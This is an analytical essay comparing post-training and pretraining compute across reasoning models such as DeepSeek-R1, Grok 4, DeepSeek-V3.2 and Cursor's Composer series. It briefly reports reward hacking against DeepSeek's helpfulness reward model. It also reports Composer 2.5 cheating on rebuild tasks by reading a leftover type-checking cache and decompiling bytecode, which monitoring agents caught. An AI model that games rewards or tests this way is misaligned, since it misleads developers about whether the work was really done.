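Post-training took 0.18 percent of the GPU-hours, which is low even for RLHF (InstructGPT's share was 1.75 percent, measured in FLOP). The share depends more than usual on what counts as post-training, because DeepSeek used 24 times as many GPU-hours to extend the model's context to 128,000 tokens as it did for post-training. Counting the context extension as post-training would raise the share to 4.4 percent.

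The total excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes the reinforcement learning used to train the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1 was trained. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, the version before any post-training, with no example answers to imitate. In each step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Software scored the answers without judging how the model had reasoned. It gave one reward for a correct result, which it checked against a reference or by running test cases, and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags.

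Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT wrote during its reinforcement learning. The answers were also much longer, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and later 65,536, compared with about 1,000 for InstructGPT. R1-Zero's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer during training without any reward for length, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives.

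But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek used it to help train a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. It made these by selecting correct answers from R1-Zero and having V3 and human annotators rewrite them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek accepted that for the sake of readability.
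3. It had the resulting model write several answers per question and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. To these it added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3's base model on the whole set.
4. It ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Reasoning problems still had rule-based rewards, but in the last 400 steps DeepSeek added general requests, with reward models as graders.

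The third stage starts again from the base model, so R1-Zero and the first reinforcement learning stage contributed directly to the final R1 only through the text they generated. Most of the project's reinforcement learning went into producing training data.

### Why DeepSeek kept reward models out of reasoning training

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning problems, including the kind that scores each step. The first was reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. The second was that retraining the reward model would take substantial compute and complicate the whole process. Once a policy has learned to exploit a reward model, the developer needs to collect new judgments on the new kind of answer and train a new reward model on them, and may have to repeat this several times in a long run.

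The evidence for reward hacking comes from the reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek built it by having V3 compare each pair of answers four times and keeping 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. When DeepSeek trained a policy against it, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. This is why DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400 steps.

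The result does show that a reward model can become unreliable over a long run. It is weaker evidence about reward models that grade reasoning, because training a policy to score well on helpfulness need not preserve its programming skill. Lightman and colleagues had never used their model for grading reasoning to train a policy. DeepSeek states that such models fail at scale and seems to have tried them, but it has not published an experiment that supports the claim.

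Rule-based grading also has limits, and DeepSeek confined large-scale reinforcement learning to the tasks where supervision was easiest. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Software engineering tests took too long to run, so it did little reinforcement learning there, and R1 was hardly better than V3 at that work. For tasks like writing, it could not build a reliable grader and relied mainly on supervised examples.

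### GRPO and the count of 10N

DeepSeek also removed the value model by using GRPO, which it had introduced in earlier work. For each question, GRPO takes the rewards of all the answers in the group and computes an advantage for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the policy than a common one.

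GRPO gives up the value model's separate credit for each part of an answer. DeepSeek argued that this credit is worth little for long chains of thought, because a prediction made halfway through an answer is unreliable when the reasoning model may later retract what it has written. In a test on a small mixture-of-experts model, GRPO did considerably better on the MATH benchmark than PPO with its usual settings, but PPO almost caught up after DeepSeek tuned one of those settings. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it takes fewer resources to run and tune.

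With four models of equal size, PPO took 20N FLOP per token. Dropping the value model removes 8N, and replacing the reward model with rule-based grading removes another 2N. The remaining 10N consists of 8N for the policy and 2N for the reference model.

Rule-based checks add almost nothing to the FLOP count, although running test suites can take a long time. DeepSeek kept this from delaying training by running the checks while the GPUs processed other answers.

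In the last 400 steps, reward models with the same architecture as R1 graded the general requests. The safety model evaluated the whole answer, including the reasoning, which brings the count to 12N. The helpfulness model evaluated only the final summary, so it needed less compute.

Halving training compute also increases the relative overhead of oversight. An additional model that reads every answer and is the same size as the policy would use 2N FLOP per token in either run. This would raise the run's compute by 10 percent with PPO (a cost factor k of 1.1) and by 20 percent with GRPO (k = 1.2).

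### R1's cost, estimated and disclosed

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, did not give the cost. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated it partly from the paper's charts, which suggested 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of about 4,000 tokens. He had to take the batch size from an older DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question. Multiplying these figures gives about 2 trillion tokens.

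Erdil used 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, with 4 for the backward pass and 4 for generation, where V3's attention mechanism roughly doubles the usual arithmetic at that length. He estimated a total of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under 20 percent of V3's pretraining compute. This would cost about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as they had in pretraining. He warned that the batch size was the biggest source of uncertainty.

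*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. The supplementary material gave the cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised paper also gives the batch size, so we can compare the estimate with what DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

| | Estimate, January 2025 | R1-Zero as disclosed |
|---|---|---|
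| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours and training R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of 147,000 GPU-hours or $294,000.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, which matches the published total of 101,000 GPU-hours. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives the correct chip count, but besthub.dev's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives 648, which would imply 128,000 GPU-hours. Someone probably dropped the asterisk from "64*8", which is how DeepSeek wrote the number.

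The 147,000 GPU-hours of post-training are 5 percent of the total when added to V3's pretraining and context extension. Epoch's estimate, converted from a ratio to a share, was about 16 percent.

The batch size explains why Erdil's cost estimate was too high, but not why it was only five times too high. R1-Zero wrote about a hundredth as many answers as he assumed, so DeepSeek's chips must have done much less arithmetic per hour than he expected.

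If its answers averaged 4,000 tokens, R1-Zero generated 21 billion tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, that is 7.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.24 percent of V3's pretraining compute, yet the run took 3.8 percent as many GPU-hours. Each chip therefore did about a sixteenth as much arithmetic per hour as in pretraining. Epoch AI puts utilisation in V3's pretraining at 23 percent, which would make R1-Zero's about 1.5 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because answers grew longer after Erdil's data ended and the 10N count leaves out attention. But even if answers averaged 10,000 tokens, utilisation would be under 5 percent, a level Epoch AI had considered unrealistically low.

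The way DeepSeek organised the run makes such a low figure believable. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, only 16 per chip, and then trained on them for 16 steps. The run repeated this round 650 times, and each round took about 18 minutes on average. Epoch noted that DeepSeek's public service generated around 50 tokens per second for each request. At that speed, one answer at the 32,768-token limit takes 11 minutes, and most of the chips may have been nearly idle while the last few answers finished. DeepSeek evidently considered this wait a problem, because it used a form of speculative decoding to shorten it.

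R1's post-training share is therefore about 5 percent in GPU-hours and probably less than 1 percent in FLOP. At 10N FLOP per token, R1-Zero would have taken only 2.4 percent of V3's pretraining compute even if every answer had reached the maximum length. R1, the best-documented reasoning model of the period, may well have had a smaller post-training share in FLOP than InstructGPT.

The 5 percent figure also depends on counting the 101,000 GPU-hours used for R1-Zero, a separate model that mainly contributed some training data to R1. Without those hours, the share falls to 1.6 percent. Including them seems fairer, since DeepSeek could not have followed the same recipe without R1-Zero. The same reasoning might justify adding DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, but the published total excludes them.

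### Learning from another model's reasoning

Two other developers reported reasoning models with even smaller shares. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how Nvidia made Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia used an automated search to cut the model to 253 billion parameters, trained it on 153 billion tokens to recover lost performance, and fine-tuned it on reasoning written by R1. Nvidia then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, followed by a short final stage for following instructions and matching human preferences.

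Nvidia's main reinforcement learning stage took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, about as many GPU-hours as all of R1's post-training. Epoch AI puts it at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.4 percent of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP Meta used to pretrain the original model. Much of the difference from R1's 5 percent comes from pretraining, where Meta used about 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek did for V3. Nvidia's repair training took roughly 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6N rule, more than the reinforcement learning. Counting it as post-training would raise the ratio to about 1 percent.

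Microsoft used far less compute for reinforcement learning on its 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 reasoning models. The first, Phi-4-reasoning, had no reinforcement learning of its own. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft fine-tuned it on 1.4 million examples, most of them reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft then made a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with a short reinforcement learning run of 90 steps, each using eight answers to each of 64 problems. Epoch AI estimates that this run used less than 0.01 percent as much compute as pretraining.

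The fine-tuning covered 16 billion tokens and took 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 30 times as much compute as the reinforcement learning. Even with the fine-tuning included, post-training would be well below 1 percent of total training compute. The 90 steps of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME by more than 10 percent, and further training did not help. Microsoft chose the checkpoint by its AIME score, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was.

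Like DeepSeek, Microsoft used rule-based grading to avoid reward hacking, but its scores also depended on answer length. A correct answer scored up to 1 point, and less if it ran past 25,600 tokens. A wrong answer scored between −1 and −0.5, with the shortest answers scoring lowest, to encourage the model to think longer when it was getting a problem wrong.

Copying another model's reasoning takes little compute because most of the work of finding correct answers is already done. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a correct answer by itself, and it receives a single reward for thousands of tokens of output. In fine-tuning, it learns from every token of the example, and the developer can discard wrong answers in advance. For mathematics, Nvidia had R1 write 16 solutions to each problem and kept only those that reached the expected answer.

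By DeepSeek's own figures, the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. At the speed of V3's pretraining, this would take around 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with the 101,000 that R1-Zero needed to learn to reason without examples. Smaller models from other developers also became strong reasoners when DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the same data. Epoch AI suggested that this is why companies like OpenAI might want to keep their models' reasoning secret.

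A low share in a model trained this way is therefore weak evidence of what it costs to develop reasoning in the first place, so it matters whether R1 also learned from a teacher model. When R1 came out, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, as Scientific American reported, but acknowledged that V3's pretraining data would have included AI-generated text from the web. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot directly confirm that R1 did not copy OpenAI's examples. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them.

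### "Small for all players"

In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the amount being spent on the second, RL stage is small for all players". He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to scale up to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI, which quotes the passage, points out that he may not have had a particular model in mind and could presumably only guess at his competitors' spending. R1's $294,000 does fall between his figures of $0.1 million and $1 million.

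A few months later, before DeepSeek disclosed its costs, Epoch AI concluded that reinforcement learning for o1, and most likely o3, used less compute than the largest training runs, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. It thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude, because R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used more than 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Given the disclosed batch size, R1 almost certainly used less than that. Llama-Nemotron Ultra is then the only remaining example, and o1's reinforcement learning could have been much smaller than Epoch supposed.

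Reinforcement learning initially used little compute, so it had a lot of room to grow. If developers kept increasing that compute tenfold every three to five months, as OpenAI had apparently done between o1 and o3, Epoch expected it to catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch warned that developers might run out of suitable problems before reinforcement learning caught up, and that the experiments needed to find good problems and rewards could cost far more than the final training runs.

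## July 2025 to late 2026: runs said to match or exceed pretraining

In January 2025, Dario Amodei described spending on reinforcement learning as still small for every developer. Six months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a model with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. By May 2026 the coding company Cursor claimed that 85 percent of a model's compute came from Cursor's own training on top of another company's base model. The developers used different units and started from very different base models, so ranking their percentages directly would be misleading.

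### Grok 4

xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. It had expanded its checkable training problems from mainly mathematics and coding to many more fields, and made training six times more compute-efficient. The run used over ten times as much compute as before. The Information reported this as ten times the reinforcement learning compute of Grok 3, the previous model.

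xAI attached no FLOP or GPU-hours to either comparison. "Pretraining scale" could refer to the number of chips, the chip time or the arithmetic, and the answers differ a lot.

If xAI meant chip time, converting it to FLOP requires knowing the utilisation in each stage. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) had to assume these values to estimate the cost of models from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed 15 to 35 percent of peak speed for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they used 5 to 20 percent in the body of the article and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is 23 percent for pretraining and either 10 or 3.2 percent for reinforcement learning. A GPU-hour of reinforcement learning would then involve 44 or 14 percent as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining.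 If Grok 4's two stages took equal chip time, post-training's share would be 50 percent in GPU-hours but only 30 or 12 percent in FLOP.

If xAI meant FLOP, the size of the model cancels out, because both stages take a fixed multiple of N per token. At 8N for reinforcement learning and 6N for pretraining, the two stages use equal compute when the rollouts contain three-quarters as many tokens as the pretraining data. A model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3, would need about 11 trillion tokens of rollouts, more than 500 times our estimate for R1-Zero.

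Grok 4's post-training could have used as many FLOP as a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only if xAI's chips were fairly busy or the run started well before Grok 3's release. If each of the cluster's 200,000 chips has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, like an H100, the cluster would need 58 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 10 percent utilisation, and about six months at 3.2 percent. Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3.

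The sixfold efficiency gain also makes the tenfold increase harder to interpret. If xAI's software made each chip do six times as much arithmetic, ten times the FLOP would have taken only 1.7 times the GPU-hours. If xAI instead meant that the model learned more from each operation, FLOP and GPU-hours could have grown by the same factor.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If reinforcement learning and pretraining used equal chip time, reinforcement learning would account for about $250 million of that, some 850 times what DeepSeek spent on R1. On the same assumption, Grok 3's reinforcement learning would have cost up to $25 million, when Amodei was writing about budgets of $1 million or less. Either xAI was already spending far more than he supposed, or reinforcement learning was well under half of Grok 4's training cost. I lean towards chip time as the unit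 of comparison, if only because a company thinks about a cluster in hours of use, but the announcement doesn't make the unit clear.

### GPT-5: a smaller total with an unknown split

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch's explanation is that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and cost much less because post-training started from a small base. Epoch roughly estimates, from limited data, that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and keep the same performance, though the figure varies with the benchmark.

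In the earlier example of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, that means a developer could match the result with $20 million for pretraining and the same $2 million for post-training. Post-training's share of the total rises from 1 percent to 9 percent even though spending on it hasn't changed.

OpenAI could in principle have kept training GPT-5 until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, which would have taken an enormous reinforcement learning run. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's training at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That is 86 million GPU-hours at the low end, nearly 600 times as many as all of R1's post-training, and 396 million at the high end.

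Epoch thinks OpenAI had neither the time nor the materials for this. Longer runs need more problems and more experiments, and experiments on a larger model take more compute. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI's total compute for developing the model probably still went up, since its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

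GPT-5's lower total compute is consistent with very different splits between pretraining and post-training. If pretraining cost $20 million, OpenAI could have spent up to about $180 million on post-training and still spent less than it did on GPT-4.5, so post-training's share could have been 9 percent or 90 percent.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) go further in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claiming that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. They are industry analysts and name no source for this. If they are right, GPT-5 reused GPT-4o's pretraining, and nearly all of its new training compute was post-training, however that amount compares with the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

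### DeepSeek-V3.2: more than a tenth of the pretraining cost

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, published in December 2025, reported a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost, or more than 9 percent of the two combined. DeepSeek argued that open models were falling behind closed ones on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training.

If "pretraining cost" means the 2.664 million GPU-hours of the original V3, DeepSeek used at least 10 percent of that total for post-training, or 266,000 GPU-hours ($533,000 at $2 an hour). That is 53 times the GPU-hours of V3's own post-training and 1.8 times those of R1's. "Cost" suggests chip time or money rather than FLOP. On Denain and Wu's utilisation figures, 10 percent of pretraining's chip time would be only 1.4 to 4.4 percent of its FLOP.

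DeepSeek started from the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, a later version of V3, and trained it on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a new attention mechanism. DeepSeek calls this continued pretraining and keeps it separate from post-training. By the 6N rule, it used 6.4 percent as much compute as V3's pretraining, so counting it as post-training would raise the ratio from just over 10 percent to just over 16 percent.

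The new mechanism reduced the compute needed for long rollouts, so a given compute budget covers more long reasoning than it did for R1. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length. DeepSeek's version uses a small network to pick out 2,048 earlier tokens and runs the full comparison only on those. The small network still processes every earlier token, but with far less arithmetic.

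Much of the reinforcement learning went into models that DeepSeek did not release. It trained separate specialists from the same base checkpoint for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model, much as it had used R1-Zero for R1. Models trained on this data scored only slightly below the specialists, and a further reinforcement learning stage of thousands of steps closed the gap. For agent training, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. The sentence with the 10 percent figure does not specify whether the budget covers all the specialists or only the final model, which affects the ratio.

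Running reinforcement learning for that long also required fixes that use almost no FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, because the two differ slightly. Training then updates parameters that did not produce the token. DeepSeek records which experts each token used and makes the training software use the same ones, which it found crucial for stability.

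### Composer 1.5: more post-training than pretraining, on an unnamed base

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent that can edit files and run commands. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), it reported scaling reinforcement learning 20-fold over Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. It also said that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model, which makes post-training over 50 percent of the total. If nearly all of that post-training was reinforcement learning, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning used at least about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining.

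The claim is hard to interpret because Cursor did not name the base model. A post-training budget of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be 85 percent of total training compute on a base that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. The same budget would be 30 percent of the total on Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and under 15 percent on a base that took 10²⁶. A company that picks a modest base can therefore report a very high share with a budget that would be very small for a larger developer.

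Someone else had paid to pretrain the base model Cursor used, so post-training made up nearly all of Cursor's own training bill and would have done so at any ratio of post-training to pretraining compute.

### Composer 2 and 2.5: from three-quarters to 85 percent

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026. The next day, responding to reports about the model's origin, the Chinese developer Moonshot confirmed that its open model Kimi K2.5 was the foundation (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes K2.5 as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a company blog post, relays a statement by Cursor's Lee Robinson that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, which would make Cursor's share about three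 times the base model's.

Cursor's part of the training had two phases. The first was continued pretraining, mostly on code, which also extended the context to 256,000 tokens and ended with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The second was reinforcement learning on simulated Cursor sessions. To test how the phases interact, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pretraining and then identical reinforcement learning runs. The copies with lower prediction loss after fine-tuning earned higher rewards. Continued pretraining was therefore partly preparation for reinforcement learning, which makes its compute hard to classify as either pretraining or post-training.

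In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported that 85 percent of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL", which is about 5.7 times the base model's compute (85/15). Composer 2.5 started from the same K2.5 checkpoint, so Cursor's own training had grown by a factor of about 1.9 in two months, up from three times the base.

"Additional training" includes continued pretraining, for which Cursor describes a new optimiser setup, so reinforcement learning's share is below 85 percent. Cursor has not said how far below. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 followed Composer 2's recipe and that the additional training data is undisclosed.

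We can make a rough estimate of the FLOP from the training tokens for Kimi K2, the model that preceded K2.5. Digital Applied puts these at 15.5 trillion. With 32 billion active parameters, the base took 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.55 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Cursor's 85 percent is a share of FLOP, its own training took 1.7 × 10²⁵ and the total is 2.0 × 10²⁵. Any further pretraining that Moonshot did for K2.5 would raise all three numbers. Each extra trillion tokens would add 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to the base and, with the share fixed at 85 percent, 1.1 × 10²⁴ to Cursor's part.

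If the compute estimated for Cursor's part were all reinforcement learning at 8N, it would correspond to 66 trillion tokens of rollouts, more than four times the number in K2's pretraining. The true number is probably smaller, because Cursor's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that length attention adds a lot of computation that the 8N rule leaves out.

Cursor may also have meant chip time. If so, and if reinforcement learning dominated, 85 percent becomes 71 or 44 percent in FLOP under the same utilisation figures, and the total falls to between 0.5 and 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model could therefore be above or below the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold depending on which unit Cursor used. There is some reason to think it used FLOP, because anyone can calculate a base model's FLOP from its parameters and tokens, whereas its GPU-hours are in Moonshot's records and were run on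 different chips from the Nvidia B300s that Cursor used for continued pretraining.

The cost of a FLOP also depends on its numerical precision. Composer 2's training used 4-bit numbers in the forward pass of its expert layers and 8-bit numbers in the backward pass. Chips perform these operations faster than the 16-bit operations common in older runs, so the same number of FLOPs takes less time.

FLOP counts leave out some of the resources used in training. Each coding task ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and Cursor's system could manage hundreds of thousands of these per cluster. Composer 2's training job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Cursor reduced idle time by running generation and training independently, and it sent new parameters to the generating machines even in the middle of a rollout. Like DeepSeek, it also reused the expert choices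 from generation during training.

The extra compute produced a large improvement on Cursor's own benchmark, where K2.5 scored 36.0 percent and Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent, barely above the 73.0 percent Moonshot had reported for K2.5, though K2.5 scored 65.1 percent in Cursor's test setup.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model learned to cheat, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache and once by decompiling Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. Grading with a test suite costs little, but tasks this open still needed other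 supervision.

Cursor also added feedback on individual steps within a rollout. If the model called a tool that did not exist, for example, the software inserted a hint listing the available tools and computed the model's probabilities for that turn with the hint. Training then moved the model's probabilities without the hint towards those. This requires extra passes through the model, but only for the turns Cursor wants to correct.

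Additional training may make up a smaller share of the compute for Cursor's next model. The company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, using ten times the total compute. If Cursor's additional training stayed at its present size, it would make up 8.5 percent of the new total. To keep the share at 85 percent, Cursor would have to increase that training tenfold as well.

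### Developers with much lower shares

Some strong models still used little compute for post-training relative to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely under 5 percent of pretraining compute at launch. They think Google increased post-training for Gemini 3, but that it remained small compared with that of other leading developers. They put Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5 percent. As with their claim about GPT-4o, they give no source.

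A better-documented example is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The institute released the training logs, code and intermediate checkpoints, and states that pretraining accounts for most of the compute. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, with about 23 billion active, and went through these stages:

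| Stage | Tokens or time |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training, on selected data with longer contexts | 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning of five specialists | 4.7 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 330 billion tokens, 8.6 days |

Supervised fine-tuning comes to 2.2 percent of pretraining compute by the 6N rule. We can roughly estimate reinforcement learning's share from the durations. At the speed of fine-tuning, and on as many chips, pretraining would have taken 393 days. If each of the five specialists had used that many chips for the full 4.7 days, which is probably an overestimate, all of post-training would still be about 8 percent of pretraining in chip time. The share would be somewhat higher if fine-tuning processed tokens more slowly than pretraining did.

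Where the institute put its data affects the ratio more than this uncertainty does. It used mid-training, not post-training, to introduce examples of agents at work. Counting mid-training as post-training, as Cursor's 85 percent figure in effect does, would raise the ratio for supervised training alone from 2.2 percent to nearly 15 percent.

In the institute's own tests against four open models from around the same time, the 375-billion-parameter model came first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks but trailed on expert-level science. Its low share evidently did not stop it from competing with other open models, but these results do not show how it would have done with more reinforcement learning.

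### What outsiders can check

All these ratios cover only final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If post-training had made up half of OpenAI's spending on final runs, it would have been about 5 percent of the company's research and development compute spending, plus whatever part of the experiments served post-training.

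xAI and Cursor announced their ratios without the token counts, FLOP or GPU-hours behind them, and the estimates for OpenAI and Google come from outsiders. The table collects the claims as post-training ratios.

| Model | Date of claim | Post-training ratio | Unit | Who says so | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% ("pretraining scale") | Not stated | xAI | Only the size of the cluster is public |
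| GPT-5 | September 2025 | None given; total probably below GPT-4.5's | Training compute | Epoch AI | Indirect evidence |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | "Cost" | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | V3's pretraining GPU-hours are public |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2026 | Likely under 5% | Compute | Kourabi and Patel | No source given |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | About 5% | Compute | Kourabi and Patel | No source given |
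| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | Compute | Cursor | Base model unnamed |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | About 300%, with continued pretraining | Compute | Lee Robinson, quoted by Digital Applied | Base model known; FLOP can be roughly estimated |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 570%, with continued pretraining | Compute | Cursor | Same as Composer 2 |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | November 2026 | 2.2% for supervised fine-tuning; perhaps 8% with reinforcement learning | FLOP; chip time | Calculated from *K2-Horizon* | Training logs and code are public |

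## October 2025 onward: the dispute over whether reinforcement learning repays more compute

The post-training ratios reported between July 2025 and late 2026 range from about 2 percent to more than 500 percent. How much further they rise depends on how fast developers can add reinforcement learning compute and how much it improves their models. Budgets limit the growth rate fairly firmly. The returns have been disputed since autumn 2025, when a large scaling study came out and Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that cheap scaling was nearly over.

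### Why tenfold increases stop near parity

While reinforcement learning is a small part of training, a developer can multiply it by ten with little increase in total compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. The table keeps pretraining fixed and multiplies reinforcement learning by ten from one row to the next.

| Reinforcement learning | Total | Post-training share | Growth in total from the row above |
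|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1% | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 99% | 9.2 times |

OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 suggest that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about the same number of points to a benchmark. If so, the same improvement requires 9 percent more total training compute when reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, and 450 percent more when the two start equal.

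Suppose our total grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's 2025 figure for frontier training compute, while reinforcement learning compute keeps growing at the pace from o1 to o3, roughly tenfold every four months. Reinforcement learning would then take 39 percent of the total after eight months and need all of it after ten. From then on it could grow no faster than the total, so the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four. Nobody outside the companies knows the starting share, but starting at 0.1 percent would delay this limit by only five months.

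Reinforcement learning reaches the limit sooner when compute is measured in GPU-hours instead of FLOP. It performs fewer operations per GPU-hour, so it takes up half of a cluster's time well before it accounts for half of the FLOP.

None of this determines where post-training's share of training compute will settle. A developer could stop at 20 percent, or cut pretraining and go to 80 percent, depending on the returns from more post-training compute.

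### What the scaling studies measured

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems held out of training. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

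R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

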